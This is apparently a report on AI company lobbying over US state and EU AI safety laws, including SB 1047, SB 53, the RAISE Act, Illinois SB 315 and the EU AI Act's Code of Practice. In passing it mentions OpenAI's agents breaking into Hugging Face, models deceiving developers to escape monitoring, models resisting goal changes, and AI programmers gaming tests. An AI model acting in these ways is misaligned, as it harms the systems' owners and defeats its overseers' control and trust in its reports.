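OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter on 28 August that it strongly supported the bill. It listed the duties it backed, including age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. It did not list the ban on flattery or the families' right to sue, though it asked Newsom to sign the whole bill. It also expected later study to "improve key provisions", so it may still seek changes.

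OpenAI was particularly interested in memory, which allows a chatbot to draw on earlier conversations. The legislators who wrote AB 1064 thought that this kind of personalisation draws children into longer use. O'Leary (2026) argued in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that memory helps the company notice worrying patterns and support long school projects. Both effects are plausible. The law switches memory off by default, but lets companies provide it to users aged 16 and over if they add safeguards.

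OpenAI's support is evidence against the claim that large owners will fight every binding rule. The law sets time limits, requires audits and allows families to sue, and OpenAI could have stayed quiet. But the law probably burdens OpenAI less than others. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before its letter, so it already had parental controls and automatic protections for users it judged to be under 18. By the time it wrote the letter, the bill also no longer mentioned engagement.

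The rest of the industry was less supportive. In July a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, and called its duties "overly prescriptive". The year before, CCIA's coalition had complained that AB 1064 was too vague. These complaints are compatible, because a bill can be vague about flattery and too detailed about audits. They also came from coalitions with different leaders, so they don't show that no wording would satisfy the trade groups.

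On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars social media platforms from offering under-16s "addictive" features such as autoplay and feeds of recommended posts, some of their main tools for increasing engagement. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the chatbot bill had broader support than AB 1709. Meta objected that restricting personalised feeds would make it harder to show teenagers content they enjoy, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. A month earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. In its letter on SB 1119, OpenAI was careful to distinguish AI from addictive social media feeds.

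Meta's objection fits the prediction that owners most resist rules on the objective that earns their money. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with no such income to protect, also asked for a veto. It thought the definition of an addictive feature was so broad that the law would amount to a full social media ban for under-16s.

The main duties in Adam's Law begin on 1 July 2027, so in December 2026 it was too early to know whether companies would comply fully, challenge the law in court or close their chatbots to children.

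### China's more direct rule

China's internet regulator restricted objectives more openly. Its draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, barred companies from designing services to addict users, control their psychology or replace their social contact. The draft covered adults as well as children. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

As that date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents. This gives some support to the Californian companies' warning that strict rules can make a product disappear. It is weaker evidence of whether the owners resented the rules, because a Chinese company can't run advertisements against its regulator or ask voters to overturn a decision. Disabling one feature also doesn't show that the companies changed what they train their other chatbots to do.

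### How far the finding carries

Rules on children's chatbots are unusually easy to win. The public had read about individual teenagers who died, and their parents testified and sued. SB 1119 passed its final senate vote by 39 to 0, and a company that opposed it risked looking callous. Children probably also bring in little of a developer's revenue, since few pay for their own subscriptions. If owners resist limits on engagement even here, they would probably resist harder where adults' subscriptions are at stake.

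Adults can be harmed in similar ways. The Assembly committee cited a newspaper report that, according to OpenAI's data, roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms. The day after the veto of AB 1064, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults. Bauer-Kahan accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Her bill would not have stopped the plan, because it protected only children.

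The finding applies best to other products that earn more when people spend longer on them, such as a chatbot funded by advertising. It is a poor guide to software that businesses buy to get work done. A company that pays for an AI programmer loses money when the system games its tests, so the supplier already has a commercial reason to fix that objective and might accept a rule requiring it. The Californian bills are also weak evidence of how owners would treat limits on the goals of far more capable systems. Those systems could harm the owners themselves, and complying with the limits might delay the owners' most valuable product.

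## How AI companies acted on US state bills for the most capable models

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote bills to reduce the risk that a frontier model would help kill many people or cause enormous damage. The bills covered safety plans, audits, incident reports and, in two cases, whether a developer could release a dangerous model at all. None limited what a developer could optimise a model for, so the companies' responses are evidence of how they treat binding rules in general. The bills are similar enough that we can compare what a company fought in one year with what it accepted later.

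### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, including a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

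An outside auditor would have checked whether the developer complied. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. A developer that had spent $200 million on that computing would have risked a fine of up to $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

Most of the industry opposed the bill. Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to duties it considered unrealistic for developers of open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was vague, that its cost threshold could change to cover start-ups, and that it favoured closed models over open ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of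 Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

The complaint about open models had support well beyond the large companies. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) shared the bill's goal but feared it would harm people who develop software openly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the bill "troubling" and thought it might protect big technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The bill would have made developers partly responsible for what other people did with a downloaded model. In August, legislators exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model, which helped people who build on Meta's models but not Meta itself.

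OpenAI objected to any state law on frontier models, so no amendment to the bill could have satisfied it. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should write these rules because they affect national security and American competitiveness. It warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The letter also listed federal bills that OpenAI supported, such as one to give the new US AI Safety Institute the formal backing of Congress, but these were mainly about research, education and voluntary standards. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because the letter did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks.

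The bill also had prominent supporters. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. One of those colleagues was Stuart Russell, whose case against fixed objectives appears earlier. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass it, although his company, xAI, would have had to comply.

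### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. The bill let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anyone was harmed. Anthropic's main request was that each company decide what its plan contained, and that the state intervene before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

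Anthropic proposed stronger liability in return. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company with a poor plan could then share the blame even if someone else had misused its model.

Anthropic argued that safety research was too new for the state to know which precautions work. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. This experience is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into law. But liability is a poor deterrent for the largest disasters, and lawsuits begin only after the harm is done.

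Anthropic also asked legislators to:

- abolish the bill's new regulator, the Frontier Model Division
- drop the rules that made cloud companies check who was buying large amounts of computing power and charge uniform prices
- give developers 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours
- stop protecting contractors who report wrongdoing, and protect only direct employees, on a narrower range of subjects.

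The rules on cloud computing would have restricted Amazon and Google, which are now Anthropic's largest outside owners. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the rules, saying that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements and that the pricing rule had nothing to do with catastrophes.

Legislators made some of these changes in August. They removed the Frontier Model Division, moved some of its powers to another state agency, and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Developers would also have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. But the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad protection for whistleblowers stayed in the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new version was about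 halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it did not formally endorse the bill.

After weakening the bill, Wiener told reporters that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The Los Angeles Times (2024) also reported that the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. Earlier that year, however, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had strengthened the bill by adding independent audits.

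Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the House, still wanted Newsom to veto the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that welcomed the August changes but found substantial problems with the bill's underlying design. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people were using a system in high-risk settings.

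A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, regardless of where people use them. His stated objections therefore can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 requires much less of developers, which suggests that he cared more about how strict the requirements were than about which models they covered. The public record doesn't show how much the companies, Pelosi or his own advisers influenced him.

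### SB 53, the disclosure law that replaced it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. One of its three leaders, Li, had criticised SB 1047, and her Stanford institute receives some funding from technology companies. Even so, the group's June 2025 report emphasised independent evaluation of frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on it.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the disclosure law mentioned at the start. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes and how it protects the model from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. But the law sets no limit on risk, so each developer writes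 its own standard and breaks the law only if it fails to follow that standard.

In September 2025, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

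They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer that loses control of a model now has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack probably didn't count as a reportable loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception.

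Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It wrote that the bill would make companies continue practices that many already followed, even if they later faced competitive pressure to stop. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not register a position. But CCIA, which represents Google and Meta, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet in opposing the bill unless legislators changed it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

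The trade groups also complained that the bill did not cover small developers, which could build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Andreessen Horowitz had attacked SB 1047 for covering start-ups. Legislators could not have satisfied both complaints by moving the threshold.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard, but not a European one. It is unclear whether OpenAI's request influenced this provision.

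SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, gave Anthropic most of what it had wanted in 2024. Companies decide what their plans contain and have 15 days to report most incidents. The law creates no new regulator and doesn't require cloud companies to check their customers. But it left out the stronger liability that Anthropic had offered in exchange, the part of its proposal most likely to cost developers a lot of money.

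### OpenAI's subpoenas

While legislators were negotiating SB 53, OpenAI was demanding documents from some of the bill's supporters. Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a non-profit into a commercial business, and as part of that case the company sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. These included Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored SB 53.

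Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home that August. It covered his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, and documents about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit. He said this raised legitimate questions about who was funding the group and whether it had coordinated with Musk. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to make it consistent with other standards.

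Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about money, since a company may want to know whether a rival is paying for a campaign against it. It is much less convincing for the request for documents about SB 53, because the bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could change its legal structure. OpenAI also sent a subpoena to the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had not joined the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

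None of this shows that OpenAI meant to weaken the bill, and there is no sign that the subpoenas weakened it. But a small charity has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, which could discourage it from campaigning on the next bill.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Its duties applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

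Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "stupid". A political network partly funded by the firm later campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, when he ran for Congress.

New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. In December 2025, the press reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with text from SB 53. She and legislative leaders reached a compromise, and she signed the bill that month. Legislators passed the agreed changes in 2026.

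The compromise removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and applied the main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the state laws, found no whistleblower protections in New York's final version. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law that Hochul signed.

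Published accounts disagree about whether New York's final law requires audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to the one Illinois later adopted, and blames heavy industry influence for its removal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also found no audit requirement in the final law. But Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, wrote that New York's law requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine is probably the better guide because it compared the statutes in detail.

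Pressure from the industry, which wanted a weaker law, may have been one of several reasons for the other cuts. Hochul may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's, which would make it easier for companies to follow both. And she may have expected a more modest law to be safer from a federal challenge, because President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws that same month.

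### Illinois and the return of audits

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected a developer from liability if its model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that it would have covered disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

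Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a test for whether its model could help make a weapon, and a terrorist then used the model to make one. To win damages from the developer under SB 3444, the victims would have had to prove that it was reckless, which is much harder than proving that it was careless. In the earlier model of an owner who bears only a share of the harm, the bill would have cut that share to almost nothing for the worst disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write stricter liability bills, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible".

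OpenAI supported the bill's protection from lawsuits over catastrophes, saying the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic publicly opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261 instead. SB 3261 would have required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The two companies have similar stakes, so their disagreement makes it hard to treat frontier developers as a bloc.

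Neither bill became law. In May, legislators rewrote an existing bill, SB 315, to follow the California and New York laws. They amended it four times in ten days and passed it 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). This time OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. A trade group for other AI companies opposed it, while Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately answer a reporter's questions about their position (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

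SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and has the same maximum fines as New York's law. A $1 million fine equals about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. The law doesn't let members of the public sue. But from January 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year and publish a report on it. A developer could follow a future federal standard instead only if that standard required audits at least as rigorous.

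TechNet told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because there were no national standards for judging AI safety. The law partly avoids this problem by requiring the auditor to assess whether the developer followed its own framework. That is easier to check, but it makes the audit less useful because, as Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI told Dougherty, a company could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

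Didech had already proposed the audits in an earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, and he later sponsored SB 315 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a duty that legislators were already pursuing, so the idea does not seem to have come from the large developers.

### California's two bills on outside checks

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills about the people and organisations that check AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models under state supervision. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, much as in Dean Ball's proposal for private regulators. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a plan for AI auditors to register with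 the state and meet standards of independence.

Registering auditors could help with TechNet's complaint in Illinois, since an audit means little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But registration costs AI developers almost nothing, so the companies' support for AB 1405 is weak evidence that they would accept expensive rules. Developers could even save money if they received legal protection in return for certification.

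### Positions and results

| Bill | Main duties | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other large companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (California) | Safety protocols, shutdown ability, audits, ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave qualified approval | Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed; Google raised concerns; Musk in favour | Vetoed, September 2024 |
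| **SB 53** (California) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No registered position; asked for changes | Supported | CCIA, which includes Google and Meta, opposed unless amended | Signed, September 2025 |
| **RAISE Act** (New York) | Safety framework and incident reports; the first version also banned releasing dangerous models | Supported the signed version | Criticised the first version, supported the signed one | Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Signed, December 2025; amended in 2026 |
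| **SB 315** (Illinois) | Safety framework, incident reports, annual audits | Supported | Supported | Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately comment | Signed, July 2026 |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** (California) | Arrangements for outside checks and auditors | Supported | Supported | Not known | Signed, September 2026 |

### Whether the companies moved or the bills did

The bills changed more than the companies' positions did. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315, a developer can release such a model if the developer's own framework allows the release and the developer describes the risks honestly. SB 1047 would also have made it easier to hold a developer responsible after a catastrophe, and none of these three laws does that.

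The companies also changed their positions. In 2024 Anthropic said a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be more likely to distract people than help them, but two years later it supported SB 315, which has the same deadline. It had also worried in 2024 that compulsory audits might miss the most important safety questions, but it supported annual audits in Illinois. OpenAI's position changed more. In 2024 it argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, but in April 2026 it told Illinois senators that states could lead by adopting similar laws.

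Wiener said he amended SB 1047 to meet the industry's concerns, and the Assembly committee said legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' objections. Industry pressure therefore at least helped to cause these changes, which satisfies one of the two conditions for regulatory capture. The other condition is that a change goes against the public interest, and the changes differ on this. Protecting small developers who adapt open models probably did little harm. Dropping the audits from SB 53 is harder to defend, because the expert group that Newsom appointed had emphasised independent evaluation.

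Illinois will require those audits from 2028, and California would not have required them until 2030, so their loss in California may matter less than it first seemed. Because the leading developers sell the same models across the country, Californians will learn much the same things from an Illinois audit. Companies that defeat a rule in one state may therefore gain little if another state passes it, which helps explain why so many of them want Congress to override state laws.

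OpenAI's reasons for changing its position are less certain. It said it was working with states because there was no federal law, and that it hoped state laws would shape a national one. It also had less to lose by 2026, because SB 53 already required it to publish a framework and the main added burden of SB 315 was the audit. Supporting a mild law might also have reduced the demand for a stricter one. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the change, because it happened in July, after OpenAI had supported the bill.

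This record fits the prediction that AI's owners resist a rule more when they stand to lose more from it, and contradicts the broader claim that they will resist every binding rule. Companies were most willing to accept duties to publish plans and report incidents, and least willing to accept a ban on releasing dangerous models. But SB 1047 also differed from the later bills in that it came first, its early drafts had real faults, and many of its critics had no financial stake in AI.

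Anthropic's position on state power to act in advance is a partial exception. In 2024 it asked California to give up most of that power, but its letter to Newsom also said that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years. In November 2026, just over two years later, Amodei called for officials to be able to block dangerous models before release. A company only trying to delay regulation would have little reason to ask for this while its largest competitors were accepting much weaker laws. Legislators could test Anthropic's commitment by bringing back the ban on releasing dangerous models that they removed from the RAISE Act.

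## Industry influence on the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies as the American state laws but sets much larger fines. The companies have lobbied on it since before ChatGPT was released, so their requests can be compared with the results at each stage. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The proposal then needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.

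The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as sorting job applicants, and left most others alone. It didn't settle who should be responsible for a model with thousands of uses. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for sorting CVs on top of an OpenAI model, the firm knows how it will use the tool, but only OpenAI knows what data the model was trained on. Large developers wanted the strict duties to fall on companies like the recruitment firm.

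### OpenAI's case against high-risk status

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper on the subject. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

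OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and said labelling would be enough. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment, and asked for exemptions for minor tasks such as drafting job descriptions.

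Some of these requests were sensible. Using AI to draft a job description does much less harm than using it to reject applicants automatically, and a slow approval process could delay a safety fix. But the request about high-risk status mattered far more, because it would keep OpenAI's main products out of the Act's strictest category.

The version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It also exempted some systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for lighter duties on developers, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI's paper affected the outcome.

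Parliament created a separate category for foundation models, meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would still have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted material. OpenAI said it supported the new category.

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he later withdrew the warning. Unlike the American licence, which was only an idea, the Act was likely to bind products OpenAI was already selling.

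### Mistral and the three governments

Industry had far more access to officials than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society groups. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels and wants to ban large technology companies from lobbying there at all, so its counts are more reliable than its conclusions. But access didn't guarantee success. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the busiest month, and Parliament still voted in June for duties on foundation models.

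The greatest threat to those duties came from national governments. On 9 November 2023, Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out of a meeting two hours early because France, Germany and Italy had turned against any rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change to pressure from those countries' AI companies. Ten days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) revealed a joint paper in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Developers would have published data sheets about their models, according to Agence Europe, and the law would have focused on how people used those models.

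The French company Mistral had only 22 employees, but Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, led its lobbying. In 2022, while still in government, O said "we need more regulation". By 2023 he was arguing that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise a protest letter from 150 companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) noted that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. His new position matched his financial interest, though he may also have believed that Europe needed its own developers.

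In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models, which became the government's position too. But ministers had their own reasons for it. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, said Germany had to regulate applications and not the technology to compete with the world's best, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Fortune (2023) described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha. The companies may therefore have supplied arguments for a policy ministers already wanted.

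After a dinner with Macron, Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This was an unusually direct claim of influence, but Polu had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and he was describing an announcement rather than the text of a law.

Two months after the final negotiations, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some people involved in the talks had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, and said that Mistral had done their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. This has not been confirmed, and Mistral had its own reasons for wanting light rules.

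### What the final Act required

In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models. As Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) explains, developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that pose "systemic risks" must also carry out the testing and risk reduction mentioned earlier, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

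The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A rough estimate of the calculations is six times the number of adjustable values in the model, times the number of words and word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments would need

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

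which is just under the limit. Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only GPT-4 exceeded it when the Act passed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". But the threshold gave smaller developers only temporary relief, because they would cross it as their models grew.

The Act also requires developers to state in their technical documentation what a model is designed to optimise for, and the Commission can ask to see that documentation.

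The lobbying papers from 2022 and 2023 make it possible to check particular requests against the law.

| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | OpenAI | Granted |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
| No references to independent experts | Microsoft | Largely granted: developers must test the riskiest models but can do it themselves |
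| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta | Partly refused: developers must publish a summary of all training content |
| Transparency rules only for images, audio and video | Microsoft | Refused: chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| Codes of conduct with no penalties at first | France, Germany and Italy | Mostly refused: duties are binding, but fines could start only a year after the duties |

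The fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum fine under California's SB 53.

### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers could follow to show that they complied. Thirteen independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 organisations and individuals.

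The developers were heavily outnumbered, as Google had complained to the Commission, but they had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups and wrote the text. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports participants' complaints that everyone except the developers had to submit questions through an online platform and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

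Consulting developers separately about which tests are feasible is reasonable, but keeping the discussions from the other participants is harder to justify. Those participants said they never received the minutes that organisers had promised.

The two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the complaint concerned consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and communications, but they also summarised written comments for the drafters, which could have given them some influence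 over the text. The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others.

The evidence of industry influence is stronger for particular changes to the text. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must check to the optional ones, and the third draft did so. After both companies objected to the earlier copyright rules, the third draft also replaced a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

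Even here, a sound legal argument may have persuaded the drafters. The Code was supposed to explain the Act, not add to it, and the title of the Verfassungsblog article shows that lawyers had also accused the drafters of overreach. Project DISCO, which takes the industry's side, argued that the drafting had gone wrong early on. Proving capture would require knowing why the experts made each change.

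### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Companies could threaten not to sign, and a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials therefore wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government added to the pressure with a letter criticising the Code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, who had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati objected that a few leading American companies saw the latest version near the end of drafting when other participants could not. They also pointed out that the Commission could adopt the Code without any company's signature, so it had less reason to give way than it seemed to think.

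The final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, still contained substantial requirements. Developers of the riskiest models must usually use independent evaluators, which partly reversed Microsoft's success in the Act. These developers must also examine the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and consider whether a model might resist changes to its goals. The copyright chapter requires developers to "identify and comply with rights reservations" when they collect material from the web, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

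Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code of Practice, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most frontier developers thus accepted outside evaluation in Europe a year before Illinois required audits, though they could leave the Code more easily than they could avoid a law.

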